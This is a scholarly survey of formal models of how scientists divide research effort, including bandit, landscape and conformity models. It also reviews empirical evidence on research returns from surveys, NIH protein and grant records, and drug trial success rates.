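Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that the models of Kitcher and Strevens are too unlike real science to explain how scientists divide their work without a planner. They apply their own test and find that the two assumptions are rarely true and that the result does not hold without them.

Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020), in *Argumentative Landscapes*, object to judging philosophical models only by how closely they resemble reality and how robust their results are. They argue that a model is one premise in a larger argument, so its quality depends on what the argument is meant to establish. A highly idealized model may be enough to show that something is possible, but explaining how actual communities behave requires more. Their main example is a different model, from Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), but they describe Kitcher's and Strevens's models as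 similarly idealized and sensitive to their assumptions.

By this standard, the simulations weaken the two arguments to different degrees. Kitcher set out to show that under some conditions self-interested researchers divide their work better than high-minded ones. He proved this for his equations, and results under other conditions cannot refute it. Muldoon and Weisberg acknowledge that he used the model mainly as a starting point and drew no specific policy from it. But they dispute his expectation that more realistic versions would differ mainly in having harder mathematics, because their own slightly more complex versions can behave quite differently.

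Strevens's argument is more vulnerable, because his explanation of the priority rule works only if the rule directs real researchers roughly as it directs those in the model, and it may not if most of them see too little of their field. In his later paper on herding, Strevens assumes that the planner, an imaginary Superintendent, has only a best guess about the success functions. The optimal allocation is then relative to what someone could know, but this does not by itself show how well individual scientists would do with their own guesses.

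Aydinonat and colleagues say that a result that isn't robust can still be informative, because it shows which conditions an argument needs and which features of a model make a difference. They recommend considering related models together as a family, since each one shows only what follows from its own assumptions. This seems right about the distribution test, which is more useful for describing when credit works than for judging whether it does. For the 500 agents, being unable to see half of their colleagues does little harm, but being unable to see nine tenths of them is disastrous.

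They also warn against changing assumptions only one at a time in this kind of simulation, because the effect of one change often depends on the others. In the combined test, for example, disagreement improves the allocation at the smallest radii, because some researchers work on a project that everyone would otherwise have abandoned. Someone who had seen only the separate tests would have expected disagreement to make the allocation worse at every radius.

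The danger in this approach is that no test can count against a model if every failed test counts as a discovery about scope. Aydinonat and colleagues partly avoid this by insisting that modellers state what they are trying to establish and how the model supports it. These simulations would refute a claim that credit works whatever researchers know about one another, but not a claim that it can work. Aydinonat and colleagues also consider it premature to base science policy on such toy models.

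Frey and Šešelja ask more of such simulations. In *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* (2018), they deny that the simulations become more valuable if we treat them only as accounts of how something could possibly happen. They argue that the models could provide evidence about real science if they passed two kinds of robustness analysis. On that view, a model that has failed such an analysis is of little interest even as an account of what is possible.

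Philosophers also disagree about how much a successful robustness analysis would prove. Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, point out that someone must first choose which family of models to vary, and that getting the same result from every member does not make the family itself more credible. They compare this to varying the stiffness of springs in a model without friction. Getting the same result at every stiffness is no evidence that friction is absent. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, defend robustness analysis against a related objection from Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova, who argue that the models compared are rarely independent of one another.

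These doubts are about what agreement between models can confirm, so they are no reason to keep a result that fails. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, however closely related the models are. But Houkes and Vaesen's point does limit what Muldoon and Weisberg's counterexamples establish about real science. All of their agents maximize expected credit and choose from a fixed list of projects, and those with a short radius of vision act as if the colleagues they can't see do not exist. A scientist who knows only 60 people in a field of 500 usually knows that there are others. If she allows for them even roughly, the most damaging result in the simulations largely disappears, provided that the people she knows are a fair sample of the rest.

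## Models in which researchers learn a method's prospects by trying it

The agents in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations learn nothing about a project by working on it, so an agent that begins with a mistaken belief about a project's responsiveness still holds it after ten rounds of choices. Other models drop the success function assumption differently: their researchers start out not knowing how good a method is and find out by using it or by watching others use it.

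### Early bad luck

The simplest of these models treat the choice between methods as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different rates and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. Each play on an unfamiliar machine could have gone to the machine that has paid best so far. In the scientific version, the machines are methods and a payout is a successful experiment.

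Suppose a chemist does one experiment a month. She knows from long experience that half of all crystallography experiments succeed. Model building succeeds 60 percent of the time, but she doesn't know that. She starts as if she had seen it succeed in two attempts out of three, which gives an estimate of 0.67. Each month she uses the method with the higher estimate, and she stays with model building if they are equal.

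If her first two attempts at model building fail, her estimate drops to 0.40 and she returns to crystallography. She learns nothing about model building from crystallography, so the estimate stays at 0.40 for the rest of her career. The chance that the first two attempts fail is 0.16, and the chance that failures get two ahead of successes at some point is (0.4/0.6)², or 0.44. She therefore has a 44 percent chance of abandoning the better method for good, even though she began by overrating it.

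Ten such chemists who never compare notes have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of all giving up on model building. If they instead pool their results every month, the chance that everyone gives up is a little over a quarter. Pooling makes the average chemist less likely to end up with the worse method, but it exposes the whole community to the same run of bad luck. In a related 2010 model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, researchers need to keep trying different medical treatments for some time to settle on the right one.

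These chemists don't need to know any success functions or how many colleagues use each method. But the example assumes that a method's success rate never changes and does not depend on how many people use it. Nobody has to share a prize either, so a crowded method is as attractive as one nobody else uses, and there is no incentive to spread out across methods, as Kitcher's chemists did. Returns diminish only in the sense that the chemists usually learn less from the hundredth experiment than from the first.

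### Leaving the risky experiments to others

Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, use simulated bandit problems to challenge the belief that scientists do best when institutions leave them alone. Their scientists mostly use the method that looks best, but with a small probability, ε, they experiment with another. A scientist who experiments will probably do worse that time, but everyone who hears the result learns from it. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, describes this as a free-rider problem, in which each scientist should want to leave risky experiments to others. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that encouraging risky work that few scientists want to do would sometimes be worthwhile.

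For example, suppose ten chemists each earn one unit of credit for a successful monthly experiment. Crystallography succeeds half the time. Model building either always works or never works, and the chemists think the chance that it always works is 0.2. A chemist who tries it this month can expect 0.2 units instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.3. But everyone will see the result, and if the method works, everyone will gain 0.5 units a month from then on. The trial therefore gives each chemist an expected gain of 0.1 units for each remaining month.

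If two months remain, the trial is worth 0.2 to each of the ten chemists, or 2.0 in total, but nobody runs it because 0.2 does not cover the loss to the chemist who does. If ten months remain, the trial is worth 1.0 to each chemist, and one working alone would certainly run it. In a group, each would prefer that somebody else run it. If they can run it only this month, and each independently does so with the same probability, that probability is 0.125 in equilibrium, and there is a 0.26 chance that nobody runs it. With a hundred chemists, that chance rises to 0.30. A larger community is therefore slightly more likely to leave the second method untried, whereas in Kitcher's model it had more reason to divide between the methods.

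Credit could correct this if it rewarded the pioneer. In the two-month case, a bonus of just over half a unit for the first success with model building would persuade one chemist to run the trial. The priority rule offers such a bonus, provided that showing a method works counts as a discovery. If only the eventual answer earns credit, the pioneer may get none for showing others that the method works.

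How much free riding matters also depends on how the risky options are related. Klein analyzes bandit games with two players, partly in joint work with Sven Rady. When both players have the same kind of risky option, the risk that they never learn whether it is good is too high. When one player's option is good only if the other's is bad, the players can learn as much in the long run as a planner would want. This second case resembles that of chemists who each favor a different rival method.

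O'Connor adds a mechanism that doesn't require strategic choice. Her simulation has 100 laboratories. Conservative laboratories succeed 80 percent of the time and earn one unit of credit per success. Risk-taking ones earn between 2 and 20 units per success, but their success rates vary, and most are low. Old laboratories close, and the laboratories with the most credit start new ones of the same type.

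In one of O'Connor's settings, the best possible success rate for a risk-taker is 0.38 and the average is about 0.12. The average risk-taker therefore earns more than a conservative laboratory only if a risky success is worth about seven times as much, while for the best risk-takers a little over twice as much is enough. The most successful laboratories start the new ones, so fierce competition can favor risk-taking, but only if students inherit their adviser's success rate. O'Connor thinks that successful risky science is often hard to repeat, and if each new risk-taking laboratory draws a new success rate, selection works against risky science.

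### Searching a landscape

Agents in bandit models usually choose among a few unrelated methods. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) instead give agents 10,201 approaches, arranged in a 101 by 101 grid whose opposite edges join to form a torus. An approach combines a research question with instruments, methods of analysis and background theories, and neighbouring squares represent similar approaches. Each square's height represents the significance of the truth its approach would reveal. Most approaches are worthless and form a flat plain, while the rest form two hills.

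The agents start on the plain and follow one of three rules:

- Controls ignore everyone else. They keep going while the ground rises and turn back when it falls.
- Followers look at the eight squares around them and move to the best one that somebody has already visited, if it is higher than their own.
- Mavericks prefer neighbouring squares that nobody has visited.

Weisberg and Muldoon reported that mavericks did far better than controls or followers. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, in an average of 80 rounds. Ten controls found both in 95 percent of runs, in an average of 6,075 rounds, and ten followers never found both. Four hundred mavericks explored 90 percent of the hills within 200 rounds, while 400 followers stopped at 17 percent. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share explored to 28 percent, and they thought the mavericks were helping followers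 get unstuck. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

This model drops both assumptions about knowledge. Agents do not know the heights in advance, and they know about other agents' work only on the squares next to their own. The model does not assume diminishing returns either, but they appear among mavericks. The first ten mavericks explored 10 percent of the hills in 200 rounds, the next 90 added half a percentage point each, and the next 300 added about a tenth of a point each. For controls, exploration increased linearly with their number. How returns change as researchers are added therefore depends on how they search, as well as on what there is to find.

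Weisberg and Muldoon instead assume that a single visit reveals an approach's exact significance and uses no resources. They also leave out credit. They suggest that mavericks resemble Kitcher's and Strevens's researchers, since both avoid approaches others have already visited, but a maverick does so because it follows a fixed rule, even if it gains nothing.

### The coding errors

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, noticed that the controls were suspiciously slow. Ten agents who walked in straight lines, without trying to climb, found both peaks in an average of 1,855 steps. Alexander and colleagues read the original program and found that two of the three rules did not do what the original paper described.

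On the plain, controls were supposed to keep walking and occasionally change direction, but the program made them stand still 98 percent of the time. The followers' code used "greater than or equal to" where the rule required "greater than". A lone follower on the plain would therefore step onto a new square, step back because the square it had just left was visited and equally good, and repeat this forever.

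The table gives results from the repaired program.

| Rule | Median steps to both peaks, 100 agents | Share of hills explored after 200 steps, 100 agents | Share explored after 200 steps, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 41 | 67% | 84% |
| Mavericks | 54 | 37% | 51% |
| Followers | 52 | 23% | 29% |

Controls, who ignore other researchers, now do best on both measures. Mavericks still explore more than followers but no longer reach the peaks sooner.

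The supposed benefit of mixing followers with mavericks also disappears. A hundred followers explore 23 percent of the hills alone and 21 percent when they share the landscape with fifty mavericks. Alexander and colleagues recorded the two groups separately and found that the mavericks' own discoveries account for the whole improvement. The mavericks had seemed to stimulate the followers because the faulty program had trapped the followers. If anything, followers hinder mavericks. Fifty mavericks explore 19 percent of the hills alongside 100 followers but only 12 percent alongside 400.

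This removes the evidence for Weisberg and Muldoon's main conclusions but doesn't show that diversity is useless. On this landscape, where the hills are smooth and visiting a spot uses no resources, researchers have little to gain from one another.

Alexander and colleagues also tried more rugged landscapes, in which a scientist holds up to 96 beliefs and each belief's value depends on some of the others. Scientists change one belief at a time and keep changes that help. In some runs, they also copy any change that helped a colleague. Copying made practically no difference to how good the scientists' beliefs became when combinations of beliefs had random values. When similar combinations had similar values, copying roughly halved the time scientists needed in one setting, from 994 steps to 508.

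Whether researchers should learn from one another therefore depends on the shape of the landscape, and Alexander and colleagues doubt that anyone knows this shape for real fields. Agents in landscape models can search without knowing it, but anyone recommending a mixture of mavericks and followers needs to know it. Such an adviser would need some idea of the value of thousands of untried approaches, whereas Kitcher's planner needed two success functions.

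### Explorers and extractors

Thoma (2015), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, raises a different objection, that even in Weisberg and Muldoon's own results, a community of only mavericks did better than any mixture. Weisberg and Muldoon favored mixtures only because they assumed that mavericks would cost more, and they did not include this cost in the model.

Thoma attributes the trouble to two features of the movement rules. Followers repeat others' work, which is pointless in a model where only the first visit counts. Agents also see and move only one square at a time. If a round lasts two months, a scientist could be unaware of work only four months of research away from their own.

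Thoma's agents all avoid duplication. Explorers move to the unvisited square farthest from other agents' work, and extractors move to the unvisited square closest to the best square that another agent has found. Both types can see and move only up to a set distance. When that distance is one square, groups made up only of explorers do best at first. With 40 agents, such a group finds 15 percent of the total significance in 50 rounds, while an even mixture of explorers and extractors finds 8 percent.

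When agents can see and move at least three squares, mixtures of explorers and extractors do best, followed by extractors alone and then explorers alone. The advantage of mixtures grows up to ten squares, the largest limited distance Thoma tried. Mixtures are also more reliable. After 150 rounds at ten squares, the standard deviation is 3.1 percentage points for a community with 40 percent explorers, compared with 12.5 for extractors alone. Mixing still helps when agents can see and move anywhere, but progress slows because extractors abandon the lower hill once someone finds the higher one. This is Kitcher's problem again, and limited knowledge of the field helps prevent it.

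Thoma's corrections therefore restore the original conclusion under certain conditions. It makes sense that extractors benefit from explorers only if they can see what the explorers have found. But the result also depends on agents giving up nothing to visit an approach and being able to switch to one ten squares away as easily as to the next one.

The model also does not explain why anyone would explore. At a distance of ten squares, extractors find more than four times as much significance per round as explorers. If credit were proportional to significance, everyone would want to be an extractor. For exploring to be equally attractive, explorers would have to earn more than four times as much credit as extractors for discoveries of the same significance. Thoma suggests that prestige and grants for novel work may make up the difference, and gives the European Research Council's support for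 high-risk research as an example. Marge could in principle make up the difference by crediting explorers for the discoveries they make possible for others, but somebody would then have to work out what extractors would have found without the explorers.

### Following the majority

Brock and Durlauf (1999), in *A formal model of theory choice in science*, leave out search and ask what happens when scientists prefer theories that their colleagues accept. Each scientist chooses between two theories, considering the evidence, a personal judgment that varies from one scientist to the next, and the choices that they expect others to make. In a large community, the average choice m settles where

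m = tanh(βh + βJm)

Here m is 1 if everyone chooses the better-supported theory and −1 if everyone chooses the other. h is the evidence in favor of the better-supported theory, J is the strength of conformity, and β is higher when personal judgments vary less. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps m between −1 and 1.

If βJ is below 1, the community reaches the same outcome wherever it starts. If βJ is above 1 and the evidence is not decisive, there are two stable outcomes, and the starting point determines which one the community reaches. The next table shows the share of scientists who end up with the better theory when βJ is 1.5.

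| Strength of evidence, βh | Without conformity | With conformity, most start on the better theory | With conformity, most start on the worse theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 55% | 95% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 96% | 96% |

With the weaker evidence, support for the better theory moves toward 10 percent if it starts below about 40 percent, and toward 95 percent if it starts above. Slightly stronger evidence removes the low-support outcome, so a community that has resisted the better theory suddenly adopts it. Brock and Durlauf argue that conformity can therefore speed up the acceptance of a better theory as well as prevent it.

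Brock and Durlauf's model has no success functions, but it keeps the distribution assumption because scientists have accurate expectations of the average choice. In the version that changes over time, they know the average choice from the previous period. Instead of having diminishing returns, a theory becomes more attractive as more people join it. Brock and Durlauf also assume a single scale on which one theory is scientifically better, which they admit is controversial.

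Conformity does not spread researchers the way Kitcher's prize does. The minority of 4 to 10 percent in the table survives only because some scientists judge the evidence differently. A planner might welcome that minority, but nothing in the model adjusts its size to the prospects of the neglected theory. Besancenot and Dogguy (2011), in *Paradigm Shift*, model young researchers who choose between two paradigms for social and personal reasons, and find that there is always at least one stable outcome in which both paradigms survive.

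### Theories that wear out

De Langhe (2014), in *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor*, combines the attraction of a popular theory with competition for new results. Scientists gain from working on the same theory as others because they can specialize and share tools, but every contribution leaves less for the next person to discover. If A scientists currently work on a theory and they and their predecessors have made P contributions to it, the expected value of one more is

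(A + 1)^α/(P + 1)

where α measures the benefit of working together. A new theory has no adopters and no contributions, so its value is 1. Scientists choose among the existing theories and a new one with probabilities proportional to these values.

Suppose ten scientists all work on one theory and α is 2.5. The value of contributing starts at about 400 and falls below 1 after roughly 400 contributions, or 40 rounds. If α is 1, the value falls below 1 after two rounds. As the value of contributing to a theory falls, someone becomes more likely to start a new one, which replaces the old theory if enough scientists join. De Langhe's simulations produce repeated cycles of growth, stagnation and decline.

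When α is 2.5 and there are 1,000 scientists, a community that adjusts in this way produces more in total than one with any fixed proportion of explorers. When α is low, a community of only explorers does better, because scientists gain little from working on the same theory.

Scientists in De Langhe's model can create theories, rather than only choosing from a fixed list as in Kitcher's and Strevens's models. But the assumption that they know how researchers are distributed becomes more demanding, because they must know how many people work on each theory now and how many contributions it has ever received. They also all know the formula for the value of a contribution, so in a sense returns are again known. Credit spreads researchers across theories in this model, though more over time than at any one moment.

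In De Langhe's model, no theory can remain dominant forever, whatever the value of α, because P can grow without limit while A cannot exceed the size of the community. De Langhe calls this result extremely robust, but the formula guarantees it. The formula also makes it hard to revive an old theory. A theory with 400 past contributions and no current adopters has a value of about 0.0025, compared with 1 for a completely new one. That suits exhausted research programs but not atomism, which people had worked on for centuries before its greatest success.

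### When success is misleading

In a bandit model, a player can be unlucky, but a long enough run of trials reveals a method's true success rate. In a landscape model, agents see the true height at once. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, also drop the assumption that experience reveals a method's true quality. Their scientists may work with a theory for a long time and still be wrong about how good it is.

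Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations in which between 20 and 200 scientists take samples from an artificial world that contains some regular patterns and a lot of noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network fitted to their data. Scientists whose theories seem to be doing badly copy parts of other scientists' theories. The simulations vary how strongly they prefer to copy the theories that look most successful, a preference Louis and Dubova call success bias. They measure a theory's perceived success on the data its owner has collected, and its actual success on new samples from the world.

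Theories looked better than they were even when scientists did not copy one another, and the gap grew as the world became more complex. Success bias also widened this gap. It correlated weakly and positively with the average perceived quality of theories (0.17) and hardly at all with their average actual quality (−0.05). But with stronger success bias, the worst quarter of theories improved (a correlation of 0.36) and the best quarter got worse (−0.57). Scientists abandoned poor theories more quickly, but they also became more alike, which made them less likely to find better theories than those they already had.

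Getting fewer bad theories but losing some excellent ones would be a bad exchange for Kitcher's chemists, because they need only one team to find the structure, however badly the others do. The exchange might be worthwhile in a field where many people rely on ordinary results, such as routine drug testing.

Louis and Dubova then used an optimization program to choose the community's habits to maximize perceived success. In six environments, the program selected strong success bias and the most complex theories available, and actual performance suffered. Complex theories can fit the noise in scientists' existing data, which makes them look more accurate than they are.

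These simulations do not include credit, but the result matters for Kitcher's argument, which assumes that everyone can recognize a correct answer. If a community can see only perceived success, it will award credit for that, which gives prize-seekers a reason to pursue the same goal as the optimization program. The severity of the problem depends on how researchers check their work. The simulated scientists judge a theory by the same data they used to build it. A field that routinely tested theories on fresh data before adopting them would have a smaller gap between perceived and actual success, so copying successful colleagues would be less risky.

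## Records of real research: measured returns and expert predictions

The success functions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models come from formulas, and the worked examples use invented numbers. Records of real research could supply measured numbers instead. But most records show only how often projects succeeded, and the models also require an estimate of how much adding people would have changed the chance of success.

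### Level and slope

A method's level is its chance of success with the people it has now. Its slope is how much the next person to join would add to that chance. In the example with k = 0.02, 67 crystallographers had a 0.44 chance of success, and another would have added 0.003. A method with a ceiling of 0.44 and k = 0.1 would also have a 0.44 chance with 67 people, but another person would add only 0.00005. The two methods would have the same record of successes, yet a newcomer would raise the chance of success sixty times as much on the first.

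A planner needs to know how much one more researcher would raise each method's probability of success, and so do researchers under Marge. Prize-seekers who share credit equally compare the probabilities themselves, but they need to know what a method's probability would be after they joined it. If nobody uses the method yet, there may be no record of that probability.

Comparing well-staffed methods with poorly staffed ones does not reveal the slope either, because researchers prefer methods with good prospects. When k was 0.1, competition for credit put 68 chemists on crystallography and 32 on model building, with chances of success of 0.60 and 0.29. Adding 36 model builders, enough to match crystallography's 68, would raise model building's chance by only 0.012, far less than the 0.31 gap between the two methods. Crystallography does better mainly because of its higher ceiling, which also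 attracted the extra chemists.

### What professors expect from more funding

One way around this problem is to ask researchers how much they value additional resources. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey of 4,003 professors at major American research institutions. They considered up to four hypothetical five-year offers from their university: $250,000 more in guaranteed research funding, $1,000,000 more, no administrative duties, or 20 more hours of administrative duties a month. For each offer, they gave the lowest salary at which they would accept it. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for another dollar of research funding.

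People who expect to achieve more with extra money should give up more salary for it. But a professor might also give up more because she cares less about her salary, or because she dislikes writing grant applications. To separate these motives, Bertolotti and colleagues fitted a model in which professors value salary, research output and free time, and divide their working hours between research, fundraising and other duties. Output in the model is

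Y = αB^γR^(1 − γ)

where B is funding, R is research time, γ is how much output depends on funding as opposed to time, and α is the researcher's productivity, meaning how much she produces from given amounts of both.

For about four fifths of the professors, γ was between 0.2 and 0.6. If γ is 0.4 and research time stays fixed, raising a budget from $50,000 to $100,000 increases output by 32 percent. Another $50,000 adds only 23 percent of the original output, so returns to money alone diminish. But the exponents on money and time add up to 1, so doubling both doubles output. Bertolotti and colleagues assumed these constant returns to scale and did not test them. Their estimates therefore describe how strongly different professors' output responds to money, but are not evidence about whether returns to research effort as a whole diminish.

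A professor's answers to the two funding offers would not by themselves show that she expects diminishing returns. If she would give up less salary per dollar of funding for $1,000,000 than for $250,000, she might expect the later dollars to achieve less. But she might also expect them to achieve just as much, and either care less about additional output once she has plenty or find each further cut in salary more painful.

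The clearest result is that the professors' beliefs differ widely. After adjusting for field and many personal characteristics, Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that a professor at the 90th percentile of productivity believes she is about 30 times as productive as one at the 10th percentile. Manufacturing firms in the same industry typically differ by a factor of 1.5 to 5 on the same measure.

Kitcher's success functions treat researchers as interchangeable. If researchers differ this much, the gain in a method's chance of success depends on who joins it. Suppose the 67 crystallographers are average, with k = 0.02, and two others have k = 0.002 and k = 0.06, a factor of 30 apart. The first would add 0.0003 to the chance of success and the second would add 0.009. Even an accurate table of success probabilities by headcount would be a poor guide for either of them.

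Bertolotti and colleagues also calculated that the professors' output would rise by about 160 percent if a planner reassigned funding and duties within each major field, keeping total funding the same. More productive professors already tended to have more resources, but the average gap between a professor's actual budget and the one the planner would assign was about $70,000 a year, roughly half the average budget. Rank, age, gender and other observable characteristics did little to predict who had too much or too little. The calculation assumes that the planner knows every researcher's productivity, which a real funder would have great trouble finding out.

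The 160 percent is probably too high, and Bertolotti and colleagues treat their figures as plausible upper bounds. The survey measured what professors expect to achieve, and an overconfident professor could give the same answers as a productive one. Estimated productivity does rise with publications and citations, which suggests that the answers reflect more than confidence. The offers were also hypothetical, and none took funding away, whereas the planner has to take funding from some people to give it to others. Only about 3 percent of the professors who received the survey completed it, though their publication and grant records were much like those of the professors who did not.

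The larger difficulty for Kitcher's purposes is that the survey estimates how much output a professor would produce with more money and time, whereas a success function describes how likely a method is to reach one particular goal. A crystallographer with twice the budget might publish twice as much without making the discovery of a particular structure any more likely.

### Falling productivity over decades

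Economists have also measured the productivity of whole fields over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and co-authors calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

This is weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it appears, because it compares researchers who worked at different times on different problems. A success function compares different numbers of researchers working on the same problem at the same time, and the result of one comparison can change while the other stays the same.

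The chemists in the earlier example divided ten candidate structures among themselves without overlap, so each added 0.1 to the chance of success. If the next generation's molecule has twenty candidates, each chemist will add 0.05. Productivity halves between generations, but returns to adding people are constant within each generation because the tenth chemist contributes as much as the first.

Conversely, returns can diminish steeply within each generation even when productivity does not change between them. If both generations have ten candidates and every chemist chooses one at random, the first chemist adds 0.1 and the tenth adds 0.04. A fall in productivity over decades may show that the easiest discoveries are gone, but a chemist cannot tell from it whether her method needs another person now.

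### Laboratories that counted every trial

Estimating a slope is easier when researchers record each unit of effort and its result. *Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022) studies laboratories that did this. Between 2000 and 2015, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $1.3 billion on a program to determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Each protein was a separate project, and each experimental trial on it was a unit of effort. The laboratories made 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins, and 1.6 percent of the trials produced a published structure.

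The task resembles the one in Kitcher's fable, except that these researchers chose between molecules, not between methods for a single molecule. A shared information system let every laboratory see the others' data at all times, so the assumption that researchers know how their colleagues are distributed was close to true. The assumption that they know the success function was not, because nobody knew in advance which proteins would be easy.

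The laboratories learned by fitting statistical models to the results of earlier trials. The models predicted a new trial's chance of success from factors such as the protein's physical and chemical properties. Zhuo rebuilt these predictions with a random forest, a collection of simple models that each make a prediction. The average prediction represents the laboratory's best estimate, and the spread represents its uncertainty.

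Zhuo's version also used past failures on the same protein, which matter because they change the slope. In an invented example, one protein in ten is easy, with a 15 percent chance of success per trial, and the rest are hard, with a 0.1 percent chance. Nobody can tell them apart beforehand. The next table shows the level and the slope for a protein chosen at random.

| Trials on the protein | Chance of at least one success | Added by the last trial |
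|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 6.0% | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 8.9% | 0.4 points |
| 20 | 11.4% | 0.2 points |

The overall chance of success rises with the number of trials, but each further trial adds less, because a protein that keeps failing is probably hard. A laboratory that looked only at the overall chance would think that proteins with twenty trials had the best prospects, although another trial would add least for those proteins.

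The laboratories did move on quickly. According to Zhuo, 71 percent of proteins received a single trial and fewer than 4 percent received more than ten. This could mean that they were exploring, which here means choosing uncertain projects partly to learn from the results. To test this, Zhuo modelled the four largest laboratories, which accounted for 85 percent of the trials. In the model, a laboratory scores every possible trial and runs the ones with the highest scores. The score is the expected value of the result, plus a bonus for exploration that shrinks as trials on the same protein accumulate, plus an adjustment for how long ago the last one took place. The exploration bonus is

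√(θ/j)

for the jth trial on a protein, so the fourth trial gets half the bonus of the first. If a laboratory does not explore, θ is zero.

Zhuo could reject a θ of zero for all four laboratories. The model assigned an average probability of 70 to 84 percent to trials that took place, and less than 0.5 percent to trials the laboratories passed over. A version without the bonus fitted much less well. In simulations, laboratories that chose only the trials with the highest expected value produced 51 percent fewer structures. They missed many easy proteins by never trying them.

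The evidence for exploration is good, because the laboratories often chose trials with low and very uncertain chances of success when better-looking ones were available. The 51 percent figure is less certain, because simulating laboratories that behaved differently required Zhuo to estimate how trials that nobody ran would have turned out. The laboratories' actual beliefs may also have differed from the reconstructed ones.

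These results show that researchers can work productively without knowing the success functions in advance, if they can try many things and see the results soon. But the laboratories faced little competition for funding or research questions, so the results are not evidence that credit would produce the same behavior. Individual researchers in the bandit models wanted to leave risky experiments to others, whereas each of these laboratories ran about 35 trials a day on average and could use what it learned from its own failures.

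They also had plenty of proteins. An easy protein in the example above fails its first trial 85 percent of the time, so a laboratory that gives each protein one trial will miss most of the easy ones. That may be acceptable when hundreds of thousands of others are left to try. Kitcher's chemists want the structure of one particular molecule and have only two methods, so abandoning the right method after one failure would be a much bigger setback for them.

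The data contain direct evidence of diminishing returns through duplication. The laboratories published 15,848 structures, but only 10,501 were of different proteins. The other third were repeats, which Zhuo attributes to laboratories running several trials on one protein at about the same time. The laboratories knew about their own trials, so better information about colleagues would not have prevented all of this duplication. Waiting for each result before starting the next trial would have prevented it, but would have taken longer.

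### Success rates in drug development

Drug developers also have thousands of comparable cases. The biotechnology industry association BIO tracked drugs in development between 2011 and 2020. About 52 percent of those in the first phase of human trials went on to the second, and 29 percent of those in the second went on to the third. Developers applied for approval for 58 percent of the drugs in the third phase, and regulators approved 91 percent of those. Multiplying these rates gives a new drug about an 8 percent chance of approval when human trials begin. The figure was about 5 percent for cancer drugs and 24 percent for drugs against blood diseases.

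Muldoon and Weisberg's objection that scientific projects are too new to have success frequencies is therefore weak for drug development. A developer can start from the success rate of similar drugs at the same phase and adjust it for what is unusual about the new drug. Developers can still disagree about which drugs count as similar, and the gap in success rates between drugs for cancer and drugs for blood diseases shows how much that choice can change the estimate.

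But these rates do not measure how much a company would gain by assigning more people to a drug, or even by developing one more drug. Companies presumably begin with the candidates they consider most promising, so the next candidate probably has a lower chance of success than the average candidate already in trials.

The return from enlarging a drug trial is easy to estimate, because statistical theory relates a trial's size to its chance of detecting an effect. The calculation has the same form as Kitcher's formula for rival theories, q × p*(n). Here q is the probability that the drug works, and p*(n) is the probability that a trial with n patients in each group detects the effect of a drug that works. If q is 0.5 and a working drug improves the average patient's condition by 0.3 standard deviations, then by the usual statistical standard, the chance that the drug works and the trial detects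 it is 0.28 with 100 patients in each group, 0.43 with 200 and 0.49 with 400. The second doubling adds about half as much to this chance as the first, although it takes twice as many extra patients.

This success function has a ceiling of 0.5 and diminishing returns over the range shown, much like Kitcher's first curve. Developers can calculate it because they know the trial's criterion for success and because patients are similar enough that developers can simply count them. Neither condition holds for adding chemists to the search for a new drug, where one chemist may have an idea that nobody else would have had.

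### Grant reviewers' scores and later output

When a project has no close precedents, funders usually ask experts to judge it. The NIH gives each grant application a percentile score, which ranks it against others that the same committee reviewed, and lower scores are better. If reviewers can predict success, grants with better scores should later produce more.

Two analyses of the same NIH records seem to disagree about how well peer review scores predict a grant's productivity. The original analysis covered more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After adjusting for field, year and the applicant's previous record, it found that grants with scores about ten points worse produced 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications. Because of these adjustments, the result does not merely reflect reviewers favoring well-known applicants. *NIH peer review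 percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better and found that the score explained about 1 percent of the variation in productivity.

They also report that if someone picked one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

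Fang and colleagues left out the worse-scoring grants because the NIH now seldom funds applications with scores above 20. This narrower range partly explains why their result looks so different. When all the grants in a comparison have similar scores, differences in score can explain only a little of the difference in results, even if reviewers are good judges. Similarly, height would be a poor predictor of success at basketball among players who are all about two metres tall.

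A rough calculation shows how much the range of scores matters. Fang and colleagues found that a grant received 9.6 more citations for each point of improvement in its score. The scores in their set had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, which corresponds to a difference of 54 citations. Citations had a standard deviation of 574 in the full set, so the score explains a little under 1 percent of their variation. In the original analysis, the scores had a standard deviation of 10.2 points. At the same 9.6 citations per point, the score would explain about 3 percent.

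Three percent is still very little, so the narrow range cannot be the whole explanation. The analyses also measured different things. The original one tested whether better-scored grants do better on average, and they do. Fang and colleagues tested how well a score predicts what an individual grant will produce, and it predicts this badly. Both findings can be right, because grants vary so much that a modest difference in averages does little to predict how any one of them will do.

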